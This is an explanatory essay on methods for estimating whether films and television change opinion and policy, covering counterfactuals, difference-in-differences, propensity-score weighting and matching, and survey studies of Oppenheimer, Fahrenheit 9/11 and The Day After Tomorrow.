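# How to Estimate the Effect of Films and Television on Policy

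## What it means for a film to change policy

Films, television dramas and radio serials often get the credit, or the blame, for changes in public opinion, government decisions and law. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have developed several ways to check such claims, including claims about documentaries that reach a general audience. A typical claim starts from a sequence of events. In 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty scrapping a whole class of missiles. The sequence alone cannot show whether the film had anything to do with the treaty, because we would also need to know whether the treaty would have come without the film. Funders, campaigners and historians face a similar question about other films.

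### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the film had not come out, or if a particular person had not seen it. Statisticians express it using potential outcomes. For example, the outcome might be whether a person supports an arms treaty (1 for yes, 0 for no). Y(1) is her answer if she sees the film, Y(0) is her answer if she does not, and the film's effect on her answer is Y(1) − Y(0). If she would say yes either way, the effect is zero, even if the film upset her. For a country, Y(1) could be whether the legislature passes a bill if the film comes out, and Y(0) whether it passes the bill if the film does not.

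Only one of the two outcomes ever happens for a given person or country, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Asking viewers does not solve it, because a viewer who says the film changed her mind is guessing at her own Y(0), what she would have thought without seeing it.

Holland described two ways of coping. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. When someone flicks a switch in a dark room and the light comes on, it is reasonable to credit the switch, because nothing else was likely to light the room in that second. Public opinion and legislatures rarely stay unchanged, least of all over four years. The other way is to estimate an average effect over many people instead of the individual effect, using those who saw the film to learn about Y(1) and those who did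 not to learn about Y(0). This can work well if the two groups are comparable, but it needs many units, and a national law or an international treaty is one unit.

The funder and the historian need answers to different questions. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and also that it had caused diabetes in their own cases. A funder deciding whether to back a film needs something like the general answer, which good data on earlier films could in principle supply. The historian wants to know whether this treaty would have failed without this film. Even perfect data on films in general would usually give only a range of probabilities for that, because we can't observe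 both Y(1) and Y(0) in the same case.

"Without the film" can also mean no film at all, a tamer film in the same slot, or the same film a year later, and each gives a different counterfactual. The outcome needs a precise definition too. Dawid and Musio point out that no exposure can be the reason a person dies at some time or other, since everyone does, so a question about death has to specify when. Similarly, if a law would have passed eventually, the film may have brought it forward by two years or changed a clause without being the reason it exists.

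### Two routes to policy

A film can affect policy through the public, when viewers change their attitudes or come to think the issue matters more, then put pressure on lawmakers, who act. It can also affect policy directly, when a minister, a legislator or a member of their staff sees the film and acts on it, even if public opinion doesn't change. Polls that show no change in opinion are therefore evidence against the public route, but have almost no bearing on the direct one. Diaries, memos and the timing of decisions are more likely to be useful evidence about the direct route.

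The two routes are easy to confuse. *Media and agenda setting*, by Cook, Tyler and colleagues, used an experimental design to study how a single media event affected the public, interest group leaders, policymakers and policy itself. The event changed how important the issue seemed to the public and to government policymakers, and policy changed afterwards. The researchers concluded that the policy change came from collaboration between journalists and government staff, not from the change in public opinion. The study covered only one event, which was not a drama, so it cannot show how often films work this way. But it does show that when polls record a rise in public concern and a new policy follows, this is weak evidence that the concern caused the policy.

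Measuring each link separately is better, but it still does not show that the whole chain holds. Suppose half of all legislators hold safe seats and half hold marginal ones. A film raises public concern by 10 points in the safe seats and not at all in the marginal ones. Legislators in safe seats ignore public concern, while in marginal seats a 10-point rise in concern makes a yes vote 20 points more likely. Averaged over all seats, the film raises concern by 5 points, and a 10-point rise in concern makes a yes vote 10 points more likely. Multiplying these averages implies that the film made a yes vote 5 points more likely. But the film changed no votes by raising concern, because concern rose only in seats where legislators ignore it.

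Glynn (2012), in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, showed that shortcuts of this kind can give an effect the wrong sign even when the estimate of every link is unbiased. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, explain that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate step does not identify the mechanism that connects them without further assumptions. So an experiment in which a film changes attitudes and another in which attitudes influence legislators do not together prove that the film influenced legislators.

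### What changes, and in whom

"The effect of the film" can mean two things. The viewing effect is the change in a person caused by watching the film. The release effect is the change in a whole population caused by the film's existence, including any change caused by news coverage, arguments at work and panel discussions. A film could have a large viewing effect but almost no release effect because hardly anyone went to see it. A film that barely changes its viewers may still set off weeks of coverage that reaches millions of people who never saw it. Claims about national policy nearly always concern the release effect, but the viewing effect is much easier to measure.

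Studies also measure different outcomes. An attitude is a view for or against something, such as a treaty. Salience is how important an issue seems, which is separate from attitude. Someone may leave a film about nuclear war convinced that nothing is more urgent and conclude that the country needs more missiles. Norms are people's beliefs about what others do or approve of. Behaviour is what people do, such as voting, donating or writing to a legislator, and law is the legislation that is enacted. An effect on one of these outcomes is at best a reason to look for an effect on the next.

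Researchers in political communication study salience under the name "agenda-setting". *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* reports that they turned to it after earlier work on persuasion kept finding minimal effects, although Walter Lippmann had suggested as early as 1922 that media might determine what the public considers important. Researchers later applied it to politicians as well, and Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, Political Agendas and Public Policy*, writes that they have gathered evidence on when coverage shifts politicians' priorities. He adds that this work reveals little about how politicians come to define an issue, and so leaves out much of what decides the content of a law. Research on the public's agenda has also been largely separate from research on the policymakers' agenda. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure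 to Communicate*, note that media scholars tend to study individual members of the public, while policy scholars study the political system as a whole. As a result, neither group focuses on how the public's agenda affects the policymakers' agenda, which is the step the public route depends on.

The usual explanation for why stories change minds is narrative transportation. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines this as absorption into a story, involving imagery, emotion and attention. In its experiment with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's. The idea is that absorbed people are too busy following events to argue with them, so they accept claims they would resist in a lecture. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 76 articles in which more absorbed people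 showed beliefs, attitudes and behaviour more consistent with the story.

That is a correlation across people, and part of it could arise because people who already agree with a story find it easier to become absorbed in. Experimenters can reduce transportation by giving people a distracting task, but Green and Appel report that attempts to raise it above its normal level through instructions have failed. Most studies also measure effects immediately or shortly after exposure. Transportation is therefore a plausible reason to expect a viewing effect, but it gives little idea of how large that effect would be a year later, when a bill comes to a vote.

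### Selection bias and difference-in-differences

The simplest way to look for a viewing effect is to compare people who saw the film with people who did not. This comparison is prone to selection bias, the error that arises because people who choose to watch already differ from those who do not. For example, people who go to a film about nuclear war are more likely to have been worried about nuclear war already, so a difference between them and everyone else may have nothing to do with the film.

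One common remedy is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe as now the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. It takes the change over time among people who saw the film and subtracts the change among people who did not. Here is an invented survey on support for a treaty:

| | Before the film | After the film | Change |
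|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Others | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 12 points | **+2 points** |

A survey taken only after the film would show a 12-point gap in support between viewers and non-viewers, but 10 of those points existed before the film. A survey of viewers alone would show a rise of 6 points, but support also rose by 4 points among people who never saw the film, perhaps because of a summit or a scare in the news. Subtracting that 4-point rise from the 6-point rise among viewers gives an estimated effect of 2 points.

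This is right only if viewers' support would also have risen by 4 points had they stayed at home. The assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the film is called parallel trends. In symbols, with Y₁ for the earlier survey and Y₂ for the later one, the average of Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) must be the same for viewers and for others. The groups may start from different levels, as long as the 10-point gap between them would have stayed at 10. As *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out, nobody can test this, because nobody observes what viewers' later support would have been without the film. Researchers often check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven.

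Whether parallel trends is believable depends mostly on why people watched. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) proved that the assumption holds for every way of choosing based on a given set of unobserved factors if and only if those factors do not predict the average change in outcomes without the treatment. A lifelong interest in politics might meet this condition if it raises support by the same amount every year. A growing worry about the news would not, because people whose concern was already rising are the ones likely to buy tickets, and the estimate would then attribute the rest of that rise to the film.

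The error can also make a film look weaker than it was. If people watched because of a fright that was already fading, their support would have dropped even without the film. *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) concludes from simulations that parallel trends is typically not credible when past outcomes influence who gets the treatment. Ghanem and colleagues compared a difference-in-differences estimate for a job-training programme with the result of an experiment on the same programme. They found a large and significant bias, which shrank once they adjusted for participants' characteristics.

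The "before" survey also has to come before the film has any influence, and trailers, reviews and advance controversy can start weeks ahead of the release. If they had already persuaded some future viewers, the starting figure of 60% would be too high and the estimate of the film's effect too low.

Even if the 2 points are right, they are an average over all viewers, including the 64% who would have supported the treaty without the film. The film could have won over only the other 36%. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, define two rates that take this into account. The forward rate is the share of people not otherwise in favour whom the message won over, here 2 out of 36, or about 6%. The backward rate is the share of supportive viewers who would not have been supportive without the message, here 2 out of 66, or 3%.

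Both figures assume that the film put nobody off. If it did, they are minimums, because the 2 points could be the net result of many conversions in each direction. At the extreme, the film could have won over all 36 and lost 34 others, in which case about 55% of the supportive viewers would owe their support to it. The chance that the film was responsible for a randomly chosen supporter's view is therefore between 3% and 55%, and a bigger survey would not narrow that range. The historian's difficulty remains even when everything else has gone well.

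The estimate also leaves out the film's effect on people who never saw it. Baker and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes each unit responds only to its own treatment; *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) lists the same condition as "no interference". A film that people argue about in the newspapers violates this condition. Suppose that support would have risen by only 1 point in both groups without the film, and that the coverage produced the other 3 points among non-viewers. The coverage would have raised viewers' support by 3 points too, so 2 points is still the right viewing effect. The release effect is 5 points among viewers and 3 among everyone else, or 3.4 points overall if a fifth of the population watched. If the summit produced the whole 4-point rise instead, the survey figures would be the same, but the release effect would be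 0.4 points.

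## Comparing people who saw a film with people who did not

Researchers seldom have surveys of the same people before and after a film's release. More often they have a single survey, taken afterwards, that asks people whether they saw the film and what they think. To estimate the effect of viewing from that survey, they have to work out how viewers differ from non-viewers and adjust for those differences.

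### Propensity scores, weighting and matching

Researchers can compare viewers with non-viewers who have similar traits, for example young viewers with young non-viewers. This stops working when there are many traits, because few people in a survey share the same age, sex, education, region and politics. The propensity score reduces all of these to one number, a person's estimated probability of seeing the film given their measured traits. Researchers usually get it from a logistic regression, which uses the traits to predict who in the survey watched the film. A score of 0.2 means that an estimated one in five people with those traits saw the film.

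In the method called inverse probability weighting, a viewer with score p gets a weight of 1/p and a non-viewer gets 1/(1 − p). A viewer with a score of 0.2 therefore counts five times, standing in for herself and for four similar people who stayed at home. Here is an invented survey of 1,000 people, half of them young, about arms control talks. In it, 60% of the young and 20% of the older people saw the film:

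| | People | Support talks | Weight | People after weighting | Supporters after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young viewers | 300 | 240 (80%) | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 500 | 400 |
| Older viewers | 100 | 50 (50%) | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Young non-viewers | 200 | 150 (75%) | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 500 | 375 |
| Older non-viewers | 400 | 180 (45%) | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 225 |

Before weighting, 72.5% of viewers support talks (290 of 400), against 55% of non-viewers (330 of 600). Most of that 17.5-point gap comes from age, because three quarters of the viewers are young, compared with a third of the non-viewers, and young people support talks more whether or not they saw the film. After weighting, young people make up half of each group. Support is then 65% among viewers and 60% among non-viewers, a gap of 5 points, which is the same as the gap within each age group.

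Matching uses the same scores to pair each viewer with one or more non-viewers whose scores are close to hers, then compares their opinions. Researchers usually set a maximum distance between scores, called a caliper, and check afterwards that the matched groups are similar on the measured traits. Both methods need viewers and non-viewers of every kind. If only one older person in a hundred had seen the film, weighting would count her answer a hundred times, and if none had, it could not make up for their absence among viewers.

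Both methods also assume that no unmeasured trait influences both whether people watch and what they think. Suppose the film in the example had no effect, but in each age group 60% of viewers and only 40% of non-viewers were already worried about nuclear war. Suppose also that support for talks was 25 points higher among worried people than among others. The difference in worry alone would produce a gap of 5 points (20% of 25) and every number in the table would stay the same, so nobody could tell from this survey whether the film or the worry caused the gap.

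Asking people about worry would help only if researchers asked before the film's release. If they ask afterwards, the film may have caused some of the worry, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. They therefore prefer to adjust for traits that a film can't change, such as age and education, though a person's earlier views on nuclear weapons probably predict her present views better than any of these.

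### *Oppenheimer* in Italy

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023) is a drama about the physicist who led the effort to build the first atomic bomb. Campaigners for arms control and disarmament hoped it would revive public interest in their cause. Etienne et al. (2026) tested whether it did in Italy, one of five European countries that host American nuclear weapons. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,003 Italians aged 18 to 64 in April 2023, before the film came out, and another 1,095 in September, after its release. The September survey was meant to correct translation errors in four of the April questions, but it also asked about the film: 214 people said they had seen it, 674 said they planned to, and 207 said they did not plan to.

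Viewers were 38 years old on average, compared with 45 for people who meant to go and 47 for people who did not mean to. Among viewers, 51% had higher education, compared with 39% and 27% in the other two groups. Men were more likely to have gone, and viewers leaned slightly to the right. To model who watched, the researchers started with 18 traits that the film was unlikely to have changed and chose among them using LASSO, a procedure that drops weak predictors. The final model included demographics, political leaning, trust in international institutions, and whether people thought leaders should follow their own judgement over the will of the people.

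They then compared viewers with people who had meant to see the film, with people who had not, and with both groups together, using weighting and matching each time. The comparison with people who had meant to see it is the most demanding, since they presumably share some of the viewers' interest. But telling a pollster that you plan to see a film takes little effort, and 62% of the sample were in this group. *Majority of Adults Expect to See Fahrenheit 9/11*, by David Moore of Gallup, reports a July 2004 poll in which 8% of Americans had seen Michael Moore's documentary attacking President George W. Bush and another 48% expected to. That November, only 31% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they had seen a political documentary of any kind.

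All six estimates for *Oppenheimer* showed significantly higher support for arms control among viewers, by 4% to 8% on a seven-point scale, or roughly a quarter to half a point. This is different from 4% to 8% more people being in favour. There was no reliable change on the other three topics. Viewers were, if anything, slightly less supportive of unconditionally withdrawing the American weapons from Italy. This is compatible with supporting arms control, because someone can want negotiated limits while also thinking that the weapons deter an attack in the meantime. There was also no consistent difference on whether Italy should build its own weapons or host more American ones, or on whether using nuclear weapons could be acceptable. With 214 viewers, the study could easily have missed small changes on these questions, but it would probably have detected a large one.

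The researchers also wanted to use the April survey, but nobody in April could say whether they would later see the film. They therefore applied their model of who had watched, built from the September answers, to the April respondents and sorted them into likely viewers and likely non-viewers. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the change between likely viewers in April and actual viewers in September with the change among everyone else. Support for arms control talks did not differ significantly between the two groups in April, but in September viewers were significantly more supportive, whichever comparison group the researchers used.

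This method is weaker than a difference-in-differences that follows the same people, which also removes stable differences that nobody measured. Here the April groups differ only in ways that the measured traits can predict. Suppose again that worried people are more likely to buy tickets and that nobody asked about worry. Unless worry is correlated with age, education or another trait in the model, worried people will be spread evenly across the two April groups, and the April survey will show no gap. By September, more of the worried people have seen the film, so a gap appears between viewers and non-viewers. The estimate would count that gap as an effect of the film even if nobody's opinion had changed.

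### How well the *Oppenheimer* result holds up

This analysis involves many choices with more than one reasonable option, such as which traits to include, how to match people, and how high the estimated probability must be for someone to count as a likely viewer. If researchers try several options and report only the one they like, they can find an effect where there is none. One safeguard is to report the results for all the options. The *Oppenheimer* researchers chose their matching method without looking at the results, then repeated the analysis with a wide range of alternatives.

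The weighting results hardly changed, and most of the matching results held too. The difference-in-differences results were less robust, and 51 of the 90 estimates for arms control were significant. Across all the methods, none of the 180 estimates for arms control was significantly negative.

The 90 estimates are not independent, because they all use the same two surveys. If the surveys left out an important trait, all 90 estimates leave it out. The 51 significant estimates therefore shouldn't be read as a narrow majority in favour of an effect, or as overwhelming evidence for one, even though chance alone should make only about 5% significant. The direction of the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice, but its statistical significance often does. The estimates can't be used to check whether viewers already favoured talks before they bought their tickets.

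Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to make the estimate statistically insignificant, though not necessarily zero. In the weighting analysis, the trait would have to explain between 2.2% and 5.9% of the variation in both viewing and support that the measured traits leave unexplained. The range was 3.8% to 4.4% for matching and 1.3% to 3.2% for the difference-in-differences.

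These percentages are easier to judge as correlations. The weighting range corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.24 with both viewing and support, and the difference-in-differences range to about 0.11 to 0.18. These are modest correlations, and people's opinions on arms control before the film came out are an obvious candidate for producing them. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, studied 758 Americans interviewed repeatedly during the 1980 presidential campaign and found that their opinions were much more stable than they looked, once he allowed for random errors in survey answers. Earlier opinion would therefore probably explain far more than 6% of the remaining variation in later opinion. It would also have to predict who saw *Oppenheimer*, but a correlation of 0.15 between favouring arms control and choosing to see a film about the atomic bomb would not be surprising.

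*Effect of seeing tobacco use in films on trying smoking among adolescents* (Sargent, Beach and colleagues, 2001) reports a sturdier result, from a survey of 4,919 American schoolchildren aged 9 to 15. Of those who had seen the least smoking on screen, 4.9% had tried a cigarette, compared with 31.3% of those who had seen the most. After adjustment for age, friends who smoked and many other traits, the odds of having tried smoking were still 2.7 times as high in the most exposed group as in the least exposed. To explain away the link, an unmeasured trait would have had to multiply, for example, the odds of high exposure by 4 and the odds of smoking by 5.5, a product of 22. For having friends who smoked, the strongest trait measured, the product was only 11.2.

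That benchmark is useful because it compares the missing trait with a real one, but it is not conclusive. Several weaker traits could add up to the same effect, and the researchers pointed out that a single survey cannot show whether people saw the films before they started smoking.

The test that casts the most doubt on the *Oppenheimer* study compared the two groups that had not seen the film, people who intended to see it and people who did not intend to. If only watching the film affected people's views, and the adjustment had removed the other differences, these groups should have held the same views. But about 35% of the analyses found a significant difference between them on arms control, and about 30% found one on proliferation.

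One explanation is that the adjustment is inadequate, in which case the difference between viewers and non-viewers may also be left-over selection bias. The other is a release effect, in which news coverage and conversation about the film changed people who were interested in it but had not gone. Researchers had already raised this possibility about *The Day After*. A release effect would distort the comparison between viewers and people with no interest in the film, but it might distort less the comparison between viewers and people who meant to go, if the coverage reached both groups about equally. The survey cannot distinguish the two explanations, and the researchers accept that both cast doubt on the effect of watching the film itself.

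Other checks were more reassuring. Seeing the film had no apparent effect on nine traits that it should not have affected. In April, likely viewers and people with no plans to go knew about the same amount about nuclear weapons, although likely viewers did differ from the two non-viewing groups combined. But the most important assumption in a difference-in-differences analysis is parallel trends, and the researchers could not check it against the past because they had only one survey from before the release and would have needed at least two.

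The study gives some reason to think that *Oppenheimer* made its Italian viewers slightly keener on arms control talks. I would not put much weight on the size of the estimate, and the evidence is quite compatible with the film having no effect.

### *Fahrenheit 9/11* and partisan audiences

Selection bias is much worse when most of a film's audience shares the same politics. *Fahrenheit 9/11* opened in the summer of 2004, during Bush's re-election campaign. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *“Fahrenheit 9/11” Viewers and Limbaugh Listeners About Equal in Size*, 41% of viewers said the film had made them think worse of Bush. But three fifths of that 41% were already Democrats.

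Salon (2004) reported that about 8% of the 5,051 adults in the survey, or roughly 400 people, had seen the film. Of these, 55% were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and only 13% approved of how Bush was doing his job. Comparing viewers with people who had not seen the film would therefore have suggested that it greatly reduced support for Bush, even if it had persuaded nobody.

Weighting could not have fixed this comparison. Ten per cent of the 400 viewers, or about 40 people, were Republicans. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, those 40 would have had to represent almost 1,700 people, so each would have counted about 42 times. The pollsters sensibly drew no conclusions about Republican viewers.

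A third of the independents who saw the film said it had lowered their opinion of Bush. But these viewers were much more liberal than independents in general, and had been three times as likely to back the Democrat Al Gore as Bush in 2000. A researcher who matched people on party alone would have paired them with ordinary independents and credited the film with a difference that already existed in 2000. Matching on the 2000 vote as well would have helped, but it would not have accounted for changes since then in how people felt about Bush and Iraq.

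The Annenberg Public Policy Center concluded from its survey that Fahrenheit 9/11 appeared to have changed hardly any minds. The survey can't support that conclusion, because nobody knew what the viewers had thought of Bush before they saw the film. Academic studies of the film had the same problem. Koopman, Butler and Palesh reported in 2006 that cinema-goers were more critical of Bush and the Iraq war after watching it. In 2007 Jomini Stroud stressed that people critical of Bush had been more likely to see the film in the first place, which complicates estimates of its effect even when researchers have data from several points in time.

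Random assignment would remove this problem. *An Analysis of the Relative Influences of Fahrenheit 9/11 and Presidential Debate Viewing* (Holbert, Hansen and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that combined the film with a presidential debate. The effect on confidence in Bush's policies differed between liberals, moderates and conservatives. So even a perfect estimate of the film's effect on the mostly Democratic audience that chose to see it would be a poor guide to its effect on everyone else.

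### Errors in reported viewing

All of these survey comparisons depend on people correctly reporting whether they saw the film, which they often fail to do. Prior (2012), in *Who Watches Presidential Debates?*, compared survey answers with data from Nielsen, which records what is on the television in a sample of American homes. In 2008, 62% of people said they had watched the first presidential debate, but Nielsen's figures, with an allowance for public television, suggest that only about 30% had watched at least six minutes. Online viewing was far too small to explain the gap. Adults under 25 overstated their viewing the most, by a factor of 4.8.

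The answers also depended on when the interviewers called. For the first debate of 2000, the share of people who said they had watched ranged from 59% on one day to 39% on another, and for most debates the share tended to fall over time. An earlier study, *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior 2009), found that people overstated how often they watched television news by a factor of three on average, and by a factor of more than eight among those aged 18 to 34.

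Films may be easier to remember. Sargent and colleagues later tested 49 adolescents who had been recording the films they saw each month. The adolescents correctly recognised 88% of the films they had reported seeing over the previous year, and only about 3% claimed to have seen films that did not exist. These results are encouraging, but the group was small and had unusual practice in keeping track of films, and people are less tempted to claim they have seen an invented title than a film everybody is talking about.

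Ticket sales offer a rough check on the *Oppenheimer* survey. Italy's official box-office report, Cinetel's *Il cinema in sala nel 2023* (2024), counted 3.7 million tickets for the film over the whole year. In the September survey, 19.5% of people said they had seen it. Italy has about 36 million people aged 18 to 64, so that would imply 7 million viewers, almost twice the number of tickets. The gap is wider still because some tickets went to teenagers, pensioners and people seeing it again. Pirated copies or a sample that included too many cinema-goers could account for part of it, but a good number of the 214 people who said they had seen the film probably had not.

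If some people who say they saw the film did not, the error in the estimate depends on who they were. If half of the claimed viewers had not seen it and were otherwise typical of non-viewers, the measured effect would be about half of the true one. Bartels found a similar problem with television news. About a quarter of the variation in people's reported viewing was random noise, and ignoring such errors made the effects of news look up to 50% too small in some cases.

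But the errors may not be random. Bartels warned that questions about exposure can create artificial links with opinion, especially when they ask about specific candidates or issues. A question about *Oppenheimer* is effectively a question about nuclear weapons, and people who care about that issue may be more likely to think, or say, that they have seen the film. Their existing views would then look like an effect of the film.

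Weighting and matching do not correct for misreported viewing, because the propensity score then predicts who says they watched, not who did. Young Italians were the most likely to report seeing *Oppenheimer*, and in Prior's debate data young people overstate their viewing the most, so the score may partly predict who exaggerates. If a survey measures another trait badly, such as political interest, adjusting for it removes only some of the bias that trait creates.

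Researchers could ask about a scene that only viewers would know, include an invented title, or obtain ticket and streaming records. Prior recommends designs that do not rely on people's reports of their own viewing, such as experiments or comparisons between places and periods with different amounts of coverage.

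## Surveys on climate disaster films

20th Century Fox advertised Roland Emmerich's disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* heavily before it opened in May 2004, so researchers had time to survey people who had not yet seen it. That allowed a better estimate of its effect than a single survey taken afterwards. In the film, global warming shuts down ocean circulation in the North Atlantic. Tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, a wave floods Manhattan, and a new ice age sets in almost at once.

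In *Global Warming Ignites Tempers, Even in a Movie*, Waxman (2004) reported that the liberal group MoveOn planned to have thousands of volunteers hand out leaflets at cinemas, and that former Vice President Al Gore was using the film to attack the Bush administration's climate policy. According to *The Long Melt* (2015), the film's main science consultant, Michael Molitor, predicted that it could do more good than all the scientific work and congressional testimony combined.

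Many climate scientists expected *The Day After Tomorrow* to do harm because parts of its plot are impossible. According to a 2012 ClimateSight blog post, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, a complete shutdown of the ocean circulation is extremely unlikely this century, would take centuries, and would not cause an ice age. Critics feared that viewers would dismiss both the film and climate change as nonsense, or would believe the film and conclude that nothing could be done.

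### American viewers and national opinion

Anthony Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow*, named after the film, describes three national surveys of Americans, taken one week before the release, three weeks after it and four months after it. His article *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) covers two surveys, the second taken four weeks after the first. Only about 10% of the population saw the film, and an ordinary sample would have included few viewers, so he questioned extra viewers in the second survey.

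Among viewers, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers thought warming was likely to make weather more intense over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to believe that warming could cause an ice age. Leiserowitz also reports that the film affected how viewers intended to vote, and suggests that it made the Bush administration look bad. The film's vice president, who ignores the scientists, closely resembles Dick Cheney.

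These differences remained after Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political factors, but those controls did not include how concerned viewers were about the climate before they saw the film. Two national samples can show whether the country changed, but not what the viewers in the second sample had thought a month earlier. The belief in an ice age is better evidence of a viewing effect than the 11-point gap in concern, because it was an odd idea that even people worried about the climate were unlikely to hold already.

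To show whether the film or selection bias caused the 11-point gap, the surveys before and after the release would have had to detect a change of about one point in national concern. If the film caused the whole gap, it raised concern by 11 points among a tenth of the population, which would have moved national concern from 72% to about 73%. If selection bias caused the whole gap, national concern would not have changed. Each survey would have needed roughly 25,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large effect on viewers becomes a tiny national effect when few people watch, a problem called dilution. Leiserowitz accepts that one film may not be enough to change the opinion of the entire public.

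Other polls show no sign of a large national shift. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reports annual polls of about a thousand people. The share who thought the effects of global warming had already begun was 51% in March 2004 and 54% in March 2005, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who worried a great deal about warming rose more, from 26% in March 2004 to 36% in March 2006. But Gallup did not ask that question in 2005, so the rise may have come after Hurricane Katrina struck that August. Worry had also risen steeply between 1997 and 2000, without a blockbuster about warming.

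PIPA's *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation* (2004) reports that watching the film did not significantly affect attitudes among 753 people questioned between 8 and 14 June. However, the poll could easily have missed a gap between viewers and others as large as the one Leiserowitz found. If a tenth of the respondents had seen the film, that is 75 viewers, and the gap would have had to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant.

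The release effect may have been larger than an estimate based on viewers alone. *The Long Melt* repeats Leiserowitz's finding that the film generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. According to an article on Big Think, the coverage matters more than the viewing because people who choose political films mostly agree with them already. But coverage measures only attention, and much of this film's coverage was about its scientific errors.

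Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found increased traffic to six websites about global warming from 10 days before the release to 19 days after it. The first of the national surveys took place a week before the release, so it may already have picked up some of the release's effect.

### Cinema audiences in Britain and Germany

Two European teams surveyed the same people at the cinema before and after the film. This removes the difference between viewers and non-viewers, because each viewer is compared with herself. It also leaves only a few hours for anything else to change her mind.

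For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues approached people who had just bought tickets at a cinema in Norwich, and 301 completed questionnaires both before and after the film. Only 5% had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, but concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not change significantly. So viewers did not simply give every issue a higher rating the second time, but the film seems to have made them more anxious about the environment in general.

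The same viewers thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes. Their average answer fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain).

Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, found a larger fall of this kind among 1,118 cinema-goers in six German cities. They asked how probable a change in the global climate was:

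| Answer | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the change was a loss of certainty. Half of those who had answered "very probable" moved to "rather probable", while the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%. The researchers suggest that people arrived expecting slow warming in distant countries, and became less sure that "climate change" would happen after the film showed them sudden cold in New York. About 80% thought that the film exaggerated but had a sound scientific core, so few dismissed it as pure fiction.

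Neither team had a comparison group of people who answered twice without seeing the film. Some of the change could come from people answering the same question again, or guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. The German interviewers said that the survey was about climate and came from a climate research institute. The Norwich team named only the university, not its climate centre, and presented climate change alongside other world problems.

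The studies do not show that the film made Americans believe more in dangerous climate change and Europeans believe less. If 90% of American viewers had been concerned before they saw the film and it lowered the figure to 83%, the gap between them and other people would still be 11 points, although the film had reduced concern. The questions also differed. Leiserowitz asked about concern and particular dangers, the Germans asked whether the climate would change at all, and the British asked viewers about their own lifetimes. A person can be more worried about something that she now thinks slightly less likely, as many viewers in Norwich apparently were.

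### Whether frightening films backfire

The fall in perceived probability is the best evidence that *The Day After Tomorrow* backfired. Lowe and colleagues also point to earlier research in which shocking images raised concern but reduced people's belief that they could do anything about the problem. They think something similar happened in Norwich, where viewers became more concerned but felt more distant from the danger and unsure how to respond.

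Most of the evidence suggests that the film did not make viewers fatalistic. After seeing it, German viewers surveyed by Reusswig and colleagues were more optimistic that humanity could still hold back climate change, and no more afraid of it. The share who called climate protection expensive but necessary rose from 62% to 71%. When asked for the film's main message, 82% chose saving the climate to avoid a disaster, and about 10% chose the answer that nothing could be done. In Norwich, 44% said they would do more than they already did, and 4% said there was no point in doing anything.

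People can recognise a hopeful message without believing it. The 4% in Norwich was measured after the film, so it shows that fatalism was rare but not whether the film changed it. The German question about holding back climate change is stronger evidence, because the researchers asked it before and after the film and it concerned the viewers' own beliefs. But viewers gave their second answer minutes after an adventure film in which the hero rescues his son. A survey of ticket buyers also leaves out anyone who stayed at home because they found the subject too frightening.

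A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of the Norwich viewers. Their sense of urgency had faded, and one said that the feelings go as you get on with daily life. Some had wanted to act but did not know what to do, and one complained that the film ended without telling them. In the earlier questionnaire, 15% had said they would like to do something but did not know enough. The viewers described losing interest rather than despairing, but 11 volunteers are too few to measure how fast an effect fades.

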